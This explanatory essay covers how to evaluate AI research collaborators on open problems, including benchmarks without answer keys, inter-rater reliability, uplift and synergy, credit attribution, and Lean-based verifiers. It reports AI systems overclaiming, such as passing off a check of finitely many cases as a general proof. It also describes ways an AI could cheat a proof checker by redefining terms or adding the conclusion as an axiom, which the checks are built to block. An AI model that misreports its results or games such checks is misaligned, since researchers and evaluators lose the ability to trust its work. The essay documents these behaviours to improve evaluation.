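# How to evaluate AI research collaborators on open problems

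## Why open problems leave nothing to mark against

An AI research collaborator is a system, usually a large language model with tools, that works with a researcher on a question. It searches the literature, suggests approaches, runs calculations, drafts arguments and looks for mistakes in them. Evaluating it means measuring how much it helps. This is hard for open problems, which are research questions with no accepted answer yet, because AI tests usually rely on known answers.

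Evaluators usually test an AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose correct answers are settled before the test. They compare the AI's responses with this answer key and report the percentage correct. GPQA, a well-known example, has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that specialists in the field score 65 to 74% on GPQA, PhD holders from other fields score about 34% even with free use of the web, and the best AI models now exceed 90%. Anyone who marks the same responses against the key gets the same score, because the benchmark's makers decided what counts as correct when they wrote the key.

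Benchmark makers can still pose an open problem and an AI can still respond, but there is no known answer to compare the response with. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems up to 12 hours on each of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, then had four AI models review every submission without reference solutions. All four reviewers ranked OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra first, but they credited its 82 submissions with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, or 11% to 18%. GPT-5.6-Sol, also an OpenAI model, gave GPT-6-Astra the highest of those counts. It credited GLM-5.3 with only one solution, while the other reviewers credited that system with five or six. Bias toward models from the same company would produce this pattern, but so would accurate marking, and it is hard to tell which without an answer key.

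An answer key also guarantees that every question has an answer, so it is fair to count a wrong response against the AI. Open problems lack that guarantee. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, points out that when a task asks for an object with certain properties, a program can confirm an object that works, but no AI can complete the task if no such object exists. In 2026 the maintainers of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems withdrew one because they were no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for their program to check.

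A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems that Paul Erdős posed, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed status from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer collection, marks the status of 46% of its records as unassessed. An AI that "solves" a problem listed as open may only have found an old paper. Abram describes the resulting dilemma for examiners, who may be measuring retrieval if they use known problems and may be unable to verify the answer if they use unknown ones.

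### Three kinds of open question

How much the missing key matters depends on what an answer would look like. Some answers are very hard to find and easy to check, and a counterexample is the standard case. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939, concerns maps that move the points of space around according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, prints it in full:

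F(x, y, z) = ( z(1+xy)³ + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Routine calculus shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends the point (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1+xy and 4+3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both points have the same image, so the map has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language).

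Over the decades, several mathematicians, among them Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, announced proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that each contained a subtle error, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* in Monash Lens. Experts can check a long proof, but checking takes effort and may leave some doubt. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, the *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. They reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not verify all the computer calculations, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing* (2014).

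A proof assistant can take over the checking if someone writes the proof in its language. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding the proof is taking longer. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is preparing a guide for human readers. The draft described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Experts are still needed to identify the main idea and where else it might work, which a researcher would want to know next.

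Other questions, such as which of two research proposals is better, may never get a clear answer. Suppose a group can afford to fund either a proposal for detecting deception in AI models or one for limiting what a deceptive model could do, but not both. If the chosen project fails, the idea may have been poor or the group may have carried it out badly. If it succeeds, nobody learns what the other would have produced. Both proposals also depend on guesses about AI systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested AI models on choices of this sort, had to use the preferences of experienced researchers in place of known correct answers.

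### Why the matter is pressing

Examiners can no longer set aside open problems because AI doesn't solve them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counts dozens solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people with heavy AI assistance. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math*.

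Tests on solved problems are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. The top score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of the hardest questions experts could devise, rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release (Nie, Liu and colleagues, *UQ*, 2025). The best models already score above 90% on GPQA, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Open problems restore the difficulty, and their solutions cannot leak into a model's training data until someone publishes them.

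Counting solved problems is not an adequate replacement. *OEIS Open* notes that announcements of AI solutions rarely disclose which problems the AI tried, so readers cannot work out a success rate or an average cost. The count also covers only a small part of research. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records of discovery, finds that a single number generally captures scientific progress only on problems where results are easy to validate; physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another on qualitative grounds. The survey also found that new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but it does not treat the increase as a measure of discovery. For Abram, the core of scientific work is forming hypotheses, questioning assumptions and sensing which questions are worth asking. An AI that helps with these is working on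 questions much like the choice between two proposals, where checking is weakest.

### Outcome and process, alone and together

A judge can look at the outcome of a piece of research, such as whether the proof is right or the result is new. They can also look at the process, such as whether each step followed from the last, whether the tools suited the task, and whether the AI admitted what it did not know. Abram wants evaluators to look at both, partly because a derivation can reach the correct answer through errors that happen to cancel.

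Useful failures probably matter more on open problems, where most attempts fail. An attempt that rules out a tempting approach may save a researcher months, but a count of solved problems records it as zero, the same as nonsense. Li and colleagues partly fixed this by also grading partial progress, which changed the order of the systems. GPT-5.6-Sol received more "solved" verdicts than Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi-K3, but the reviewers found a solution or substantial progress in only 63% of its reviews, against 73% and 74% for the other two. They also recorded overclaiming, which wastes a researcher's time even when much of the mathematics is sound. For instance, a system might check finitely many cases and present the result as a proof for infinitely many.

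Judging process has its own weakness, because a session can be orderly, candid and well reasoned and still lead nowhere. Evaluators have to find out by experiment whether good process brings good results.

It also matters whether the AI worked alone or with a person. In *OpenProblemBench*, each system worked alone, receiving a problem statement and returning one submission. Even without a human collaborator, the score depends partly on the software around the model. When Li and colleagues moved Qwen3.8-Max from one agent program to another and kept the same reviewer, the number of problems it solved fell from seven to five.

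Credit is much harder to divide when a person is involved. The Riemann proof came out of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to press coverage summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Epoch AI has had to keep revising how it assigns credit. It used to credit AI with solving a problem only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and credited humans otherwise. It credited the humans when a team working with AI settled a long-standing question about a symmetry group called M₂₃, though one team member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous.

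A record of problems an AI solved alone can help rank AI systems, but it is only indirect evidence of what someone choosing a research partner needs to know, which is how much further a person gets with the AI than without it. Solutions that seem to be the AI's alone can also involve human help. *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that even when the prompt was generic, people may have used expertise to choose the problem and verify the solution.

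### Reliability, validity and agreement by chance

Without an answer key, somebody has to judge the work, and those judgments need testing too. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because four reviewers who share a misconception about a lemma will agree and all be wrong, but poor reliability limits validity. If one of Li and colleagues' reviewers accepts 15 submissions as solutions and another accepts 9 from the same set, they disagree on at least six, and one of them is wrong about each of those.

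Testing whether judgments are valid requires known correct answers to compare them with, and open problems have none. Nie and colleagues, who gathered 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, instead tested their AI validators on 500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has an answer key, and on 30 answered questions they had picked by the same criteria as the unanswered ones. Stronger models improved faster at checking answers than at producing them, which is encouraging. But these results may not carry over to the unanswered questions, which may have stayed unanswered because they are harder to judge. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that such validators are often wrong, and use them to weed out bad answers before people review the rest.

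Reliability is easier to test, because it takes only a second opinion. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but this flatters them, since two people who hand out verdicts at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of cases on which the judges agree. "Expected" is the share on which they would agree by chance if each judge gave verdicts in their usual proportions regardless of the case. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

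Suppose two experts each read the records of 100 research sessions with an AI. Each calls 80 of them useful, and they give the same verdict on 70. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, because both would say "useful" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "not useful" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. These totals imply that both experts said "useful" 65 times, both said "not useful" 5 times, and they split on the other 30. The important question is which sessions were no use, and the experts hardly agree on it. Of the 20 sessions that one expert rejected, the other rejected only 5, when random verdicts would have given 4.

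If each expert had called 50 sessions useful and they had again agreed on 70, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.4. The same raw agreement can therefore mean different things. Kappa can also mislead, by making agreement look poor when nearly every session gets the same verdict. Two experts who each call 95 sessions useful and agree on 92 get a kappa of only 0.16, though they rarely differ. It is safest to read raw agreement and kappa together.

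Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no verdicts and other categories. For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 7, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored. The rest of the variation comes from differences between judges and from noise.

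## What makes an AI useful to a researcher

Two experts can also disagree about whether an AI was useful because they mean different things by "useful". One may mean what the AI achieves alone, which is what most benchmarks measure, while the other may mean uplift, the difference between what a researcher achieves with the AI and what the same or a comparable researcher achieves without it. A stricter standard is synergy, the difference between what the researcher and the AI achieve together and what the better of the two achieves alone. Credit is how much of a particular finished result came from the AI.

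Suppose a researcher alone solves 20% of a set of problems, an AI alone solves 50%, and the two together solve 45%. Then:

uplift = together − researcher alone = 45 − 20 = +25 points

synergy = together − better of the two alone = 45 − 50 = −5 points

The researcher more than doubles their success rate by using the AI, although the AI would have done better alone. With 100 problems, this could happen if the researcher talked the AI out of 12 of its 50 correct solutions and contributed 7 that it would have missed. A university deciding whether to buy the AI for its staff should look at uplift, while someone deciding whether the AI needs a researcher should look at synergy. Neither number shows how much credit each deserves, because the percentages could be the same whether the researcher copied every solution from the AI or the two shared the work on each one.

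### How far the quantities come apart

The best-known evidence predates most research on chatbots. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Average uplift was therefore positive and average synergy negative, as in the example.

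Synergy averaged +0.46 when people working alone did better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues point to a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Synergy was also higher when people had to create something (+0.19) than when they had to choose between options (−0.27). Research involves a lot of creating, but the figure for creation rests on only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero.

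Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and read studies of generative AI, and found an uplift of 0.53 and a synergy of −0.35 across 420 papers. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the synergy figure is less certain than the uplift figure. It also left out preprints, so the newest models are probably missing.

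Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the 2024 figures understate synergy because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind those figures included outcome feedback, where participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice, synergy was about +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, but the positive figure is uncertain and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Nobody can give this feedback on an open problem, so researchers might do better if they first practiced with the AI on solved problems from the same field.

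Uplift also depends on the person using the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Uplift averaged 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working with GPT-4o also outscored GPT-4o alone. Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at working alone, with an estimated correlation of at most 0.64. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had benefited more from working with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Uplift measured with a handful of experienced users may therefore not apply to other people.

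*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI's solo score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. In the study, 45 students and recent graduates, all regular users of AI coding tools, did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They passed 18.89% of their attempts alone (17 of 90) and 31.11% with Copilot (28 of 90). Claude Sonnet 4, working through Copilot without a person, passed only 0.67%. Yet about half the participants reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, so it helped them with more than writing out code.

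| Setting | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 50% | 45% | +25 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| *CentaurEval* coding tasks | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | +12.2 | +12.2 |

To get this contrast, Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of sample versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The AI's failure alone is therefore a result of how they selected the tasks, and only the uplift is a finding. The study shows that an AI can help a lot with work that it cannot do alone, but not how common such work is.

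### The case for testing people and AI together

If solo scores are a poor guide to uplift, evaluators should test people and AI together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations". They argue that because benchmarks direct research and current ones usually leave people out, joint tests would steer developers toward AI that augments people instead of replacing them. Evaluators could also measure qualities such as helpfulness directly, on harder, more realistic tasks. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ai centaur benchmarks*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own centaur evaluations.

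Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version of the argument in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They also start from the premise that developers build what benchmarks reward, and add that the field usually calls a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human baseline. They conclude that the field is drifting toward substitutes for human labor, which could depress wages and leave people with less influence. This conclusion is open to doubt, since companies may build substitutes simply because customers will pay for them, whatever the benchmarks reward.

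Kulveit and colleagues also argue that tests of an AI working alone rarely cover what a good partner does, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what the other person knows or helping them learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that making an AI more accurate alone can make the human-AI team less effective, because people find the AI harder to predict. They also argue that some effects appear only when a person and an AI work together. Evaluators who study whether AI could help someone build a bioweapon already test, in effect, a person with an AI, since testing the AI alone would understate the danger. For someone choosing a research partner, the abilities that solo tests miss are reason enough to look beyond those tests, whatever their view of the labor market.

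Kulveit and colleagues would use solo tests for cheap screening and simulated users during development, and save real participants for systems close to release. They suggest a first study in which developers fix real software issues under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, both working together live, and both taking turns. They accept that people are expensive to test and vary in skill, and that simulated users probably lack the biases and fatigue of real ones. Shared testing platforms would lower the cost, and comparing each person with themselves would reduce the noise.

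Evaluators need to test the AI both alone and with a researcher to find out whether it does better alone. A harder objection, that joint testing is pointless once the AI does better alone, is therefore a reason to include an AI-alone condition. In the worked example, the joint score of 45% partly measures how much the researcher hindered the AI. This problem is likely to grow, and Luo and colleagues concede that better AI may solve some of their tasks unaided.

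When an AI is said to have solved an open problem alone, people have usually still done some of the work. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The agent found those 13 without help, but people had to pick them out before they were of any use.

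An AI may also outperform people at one stage of a project and not at the next. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a language model whose contributors judged that AI could run experiments with high autonomy but needed much more human involvement in designing the model's architecture. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where a program can confirm the answer, because the AI may need no partner there, and much weaker where somebody has to choose the question or judge whether the answer addresses it.

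### Four hard cases

An AI may find the answer in an old paper. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's list did not mark as solved. Nine of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers also had precedents. The agent found the published solution for five, and for the other four it produced its own before people found an earlier one. One problem had been answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently did not notice. Mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved, so the uplift in such cases is large if achievement means knowing the answer, but zero if it means proving something new. Evaluators have to decide which they mean before the session starts.

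The uplift from an AI that exposes bad ideas early also depends on how evaluators measure it. Suppose that one in four of a researcher's ideas is good, and that each idea takes four months either to work out or to fail. Working alone, the researcher completes 0.75 good ideas a year on average. If an AI exposes each bad idea after one month, the average idea takes 1.75 months (a quarter take four months and the rest take one), and the researcher completes about 1.7 good ideas a year. A score for a single session would miss this gain, because most of the useful sessions end without a result. It would also miss the AI's mistakes. If the AI wrongly talked the researcher out of half their good ideas, also after a month each, they would still complete about 1.1 a year, more than when working alone, but they might never learn what they had lost.

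An AI that speeds a team down a wrong path helps if the team would have taken that path anyway, because they reach the dead end sooner. It does harm if it leads them to choose the path or stay on it. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, warns that an agent may keep going in an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the research plan lacks detail. Counts of experiments run or pages drafted would then rise while the uplift turned negative. Aletheia's technically correct answers carry a similar risk, because 50 of the 63 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. A team that mistook one of these for a solution to the intended problem might build on it for weeks.

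Sometimes the AI supplies the idea. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo asked Aletheia about a problem on independent sets (sets of points in a network with no two directly connected). Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia produced an outline with the crucial ideas, which the two mathematicians turned into a complete proof, finding simpler arguments for some parts. Aletheia alone produced only an outline, so the finished proof suggests positive synergy.

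If the AI supplies a complete proof and the human only checks it, a count of solved problems makes the human look unnecessary. Penalizing wrong answers can change that. Suppose that in the worked example the AI answers all 100 problems and gets 50 wrong, while the researcher, alone or with the AI, submits only correct answers. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, the AI alone scores 0, the researcher alone 20 and the two together 45. Synergy rises from −5 to +25, although the answers are the same. The penalty should reflect the burden that wrong answers impose in practice, which is heavy when checking takes an expert several days.

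### Who gets the credit

A finished paper is poor evidence of who contributed what. People wrote the final versions of all the papers from the Aletheia project because they believed that only a human author can be accountable for a paper's contents. In one of these papers, the mathematicians replaced their own proof with one an AI had found because they preferred it. Incentives also distort what people say about AI's role. Feng and colleagues point out that AI's proponents gain from exaggerating what it can do, and that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating how much it did for them.

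A session record, the full log of prompts, replies and files, is better evidence because it shows who wrote down an idea first. Feng and colleagues propose a short public version, the "human-AI interaction card". Their card for a paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051 lists each contribution in order. Aletheia solved the original problem. The human authors proved a more general version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think, another Google model, proposed one without a rigorous proof. The human authors then generalized the result further and proved it. When the AI's contribution was essential, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and raw outputs.

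Even a full session record omits what the researcher worked out away from the keyboard and what the AI learned in training. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied published solutions, but they acknowledge that it could have learned them in training, a possibility they call "subconscious plagiarism". People can also misread what happened. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a result that some briefly thought was based on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant that AI had not solved the problem autonomously. The mathematician Terence Tao helped settle the matter by vouching for the AI's autonomy.

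Labels for degrees of autonomy summarize all this with a letter or a number. Feng and colleagues use H for mainly human work, C for collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for results whose core content came from the AI without essential human intervention. They rate mathematical significance separately, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They gave most of Aletheia's new Erdős solutions A0 and Lee and Seo's paper C2. The separate scales keep readers from mistaking independence for importance. But the scheme is not meant to capture uplift, so if talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea that the AI did not itself contribute, the result counts as H, even if the research would never have happened without that conversation.

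Other scales use the same numbers for different things. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Level 4 is an agent that works for hours or days on a researcher's plan, with people reviewing it from time to time. In *ZGCM-1*, Level 4 means the AI independently plans and carries out work toward goals people have set. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a Level 4 system formulates its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field. Readers learn very little from a paper that reports "Level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale.

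In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The human author gets credit for the remainder, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. Guo still wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, but would not base credit on whether a person or an AI did the work. Guo thinks nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's prose, so the same subtraction should apply to every paper. No disclosure rule can remove the advantage of concealing AI use, but this subtraction does, because authors get no credit for work AI can reproduce whether or not they disclose it.

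Guo's method subtracts from an author's credit whatever standard tools can reproduce, but that is hard to determine. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered to an earlier version of Gemini Deep Think, running on the same underlying model, and it solved 8 of them with about twice the computing power. The amount subtracted therefore depends on the tool chosen, and it will grow as tools improve, so an author's credit could shrink years after publication. Fair tests are also hard to run, because an AI may find the published paper or have seen it in training, and because an argument is easier to reproduce once someone has stated the right theorem. The method also assumes that contributions can be separated, and the M₂₃ team doubted that theirs could be. It may be a reasonable way to judge mathematicians, but it would credit an AI with work that the AI could have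 done but took no part in.

If three computer scientists published an algorithm and stated that an AI came up with the main ideas while they only verified and simplified the work, the result would be an A on Feng and colleagues' scale. Guo's subtraction would probably leave the three with little beyond choosing the problem and taking responsibility. Their statement would be fairly credible because they gave away credit they could have kept, although a result by AI also attracts attention. Without the statement, readers would probably assume that the three had devised the algorithm themselves.

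Credit is harder to settle when the participants disagree. A company might announce that its AI agents had made a discovery in biology, and a university team might reply that it had earlier described the same finding to the company's AI in a private session. The agents' session records could help to show how much people steered the search, but ruling out that the model had learned the finding in training would require an audit of the training data. Settling who deserves credit would also not determine the uplift. Even if the AI did all the work unaided, the search may have given biologists little that they would not soon have learned anyway if the university team was about to publish.

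## Checking an answer nobody had in advance

Uplift and credit matter only if the AI's work is sound, and on an open problem evaluators have to establish that without an answer key. They do this by deciding beforehand what any correct answer must satisfy. The strictest check is a computer program that accepts or rejects the answer. If no program can do this, a scientist can list the conditions a good answer would meet. If nobody has listed any conditions, another AI model can read the answer and give an opinion. The looser checks can be used on far more research, but they are wrong more often.

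### Objects that a program can check

Hadamard matrices, like counterexamples, can be hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Until 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. A grid that size has 446,224 places, so there are 2^446,224 possible grids, far too many for any computer to search. A program can check one grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes seconds at most.

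Epoch AI built *FrontierMath: Open Problems* from questions like this one. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every number. For these, the AI must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for one to be found by search. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

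The program cannot measure how much a solution matters, so mathematicians rate each problem's importance before anyone solves it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four levels. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. The solution to a "breakthrough" problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Rating problems in advance should stop people from deciding, after an AI solves a problem, that the problem was never important.

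Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI had settled a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which Brian had rated moderately interesting. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, as he had expected to do for any solution. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem fell below the minimum level of importance. It had removed another AI-solved problem in March for a similar reason. Both decisions may well have been right, but they show that an expert's estimate of a problem's importance can change once the answer is known.

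Verifiers can be wrong too. Epoch AI tests them on variants of the problems that have known solutions, but in July it withdrew two problems because their verifiers would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning a single crossing change can untie it. The collection started with this as an example of a "breakthrough" problem.

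Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the required object does not exist or is too large to check. If the true figure were 30%, a perfect AI could solve only 35 of 50 problems, and nobody would know which 35. Epoch AI also retires each problem once somebody solves it, because later systems could look up the solution. It therefore does not give AI systems percentage scores. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the collection is meant to provide a "denominator", a fixed list of interesting problems for judging how common AI successes are.

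The collection grew from 14 problems in the pilot to 50 in July 2026. In August, an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, pending further reports on how much the people had contributed to the main ideas. The verifier could confirm that the matrix was correct, but not how much the people had contributed.

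### Proofs that a program can check

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so a program has no object to test. It can still check the proof if the AI writes it for a proof assistant such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark on this principle. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao had identified four weaknesses in the evidence from announced solutions, and Adamczewski and Bloom wanted their benchmark to fix them.

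Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. *OEIS Open* makes the same two complaints. Tao also complained that people rarely publish their prompts, so a skilled mathematician may have steered the AI to an unknown degree, and that the solution may owe a lot to published work the AI saw in training. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different AI models have rarely tried the same problems under the same conditions, so nobody can tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve problems of a given difficulty.

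OpenAI's announcements illustrate two of these. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI staff presented solutions already in the literature as breakthroughs. In August 2026 the company published ten new results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent money on without solving them.

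For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website. He chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. An AI can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false one is still a fair task, though in the older collection it often isn't. A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms. Each AI model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It works without human help or internet access, but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

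Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, determines whether a proof passes. It first confirms that the AI's theorem matches the statement Epoch AI set exactly, with every definition unchanged. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks each inference. These checks block the obvious ways to cheat, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or adding the conclusion as an axiom.

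Epoch AI first tested five AI models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs (problem 74) for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums (problem 126) for $247. Two other OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

The difference between 3% and 0% could easily have been luck, since a model that solves 3% of such problems on average will solve none of a set of 68 about 13% of the time. But Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on more attempts, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Counting all runs, the model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It could clearly solve those two reliably, and each of the other models failed at both.

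Other successes were less dependable. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and succeeded in one of three attempts at each of problems 548 and 571. An AI with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. Anyone who hears only about the successful attempt will overestimate how likely the AI is to solve the problem again.

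The score also depends on the budget the evaluators set. During the test, Epoch AI used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published those of GPT-6 Astra, which turned out to be about twice as high. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, they had to exclude a third solution, the disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 4.4%. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem", so the limit excluded what may be the most historic result of the run.

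Most of the cost comes from failed attempts. The two official solutions cost $465 together, but GPT-6 Astra's whole run would have cost about $20,000 at $300 per problem, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, which is about $44,000 per solved problem.

An AI with good mathematical ideas can still score low, because it must also translate them into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A mathematician working with an AI could just cite that theorem. Epoch AI left Lean out of its older collection partly to test mathematical ability separately from translation into Lean.

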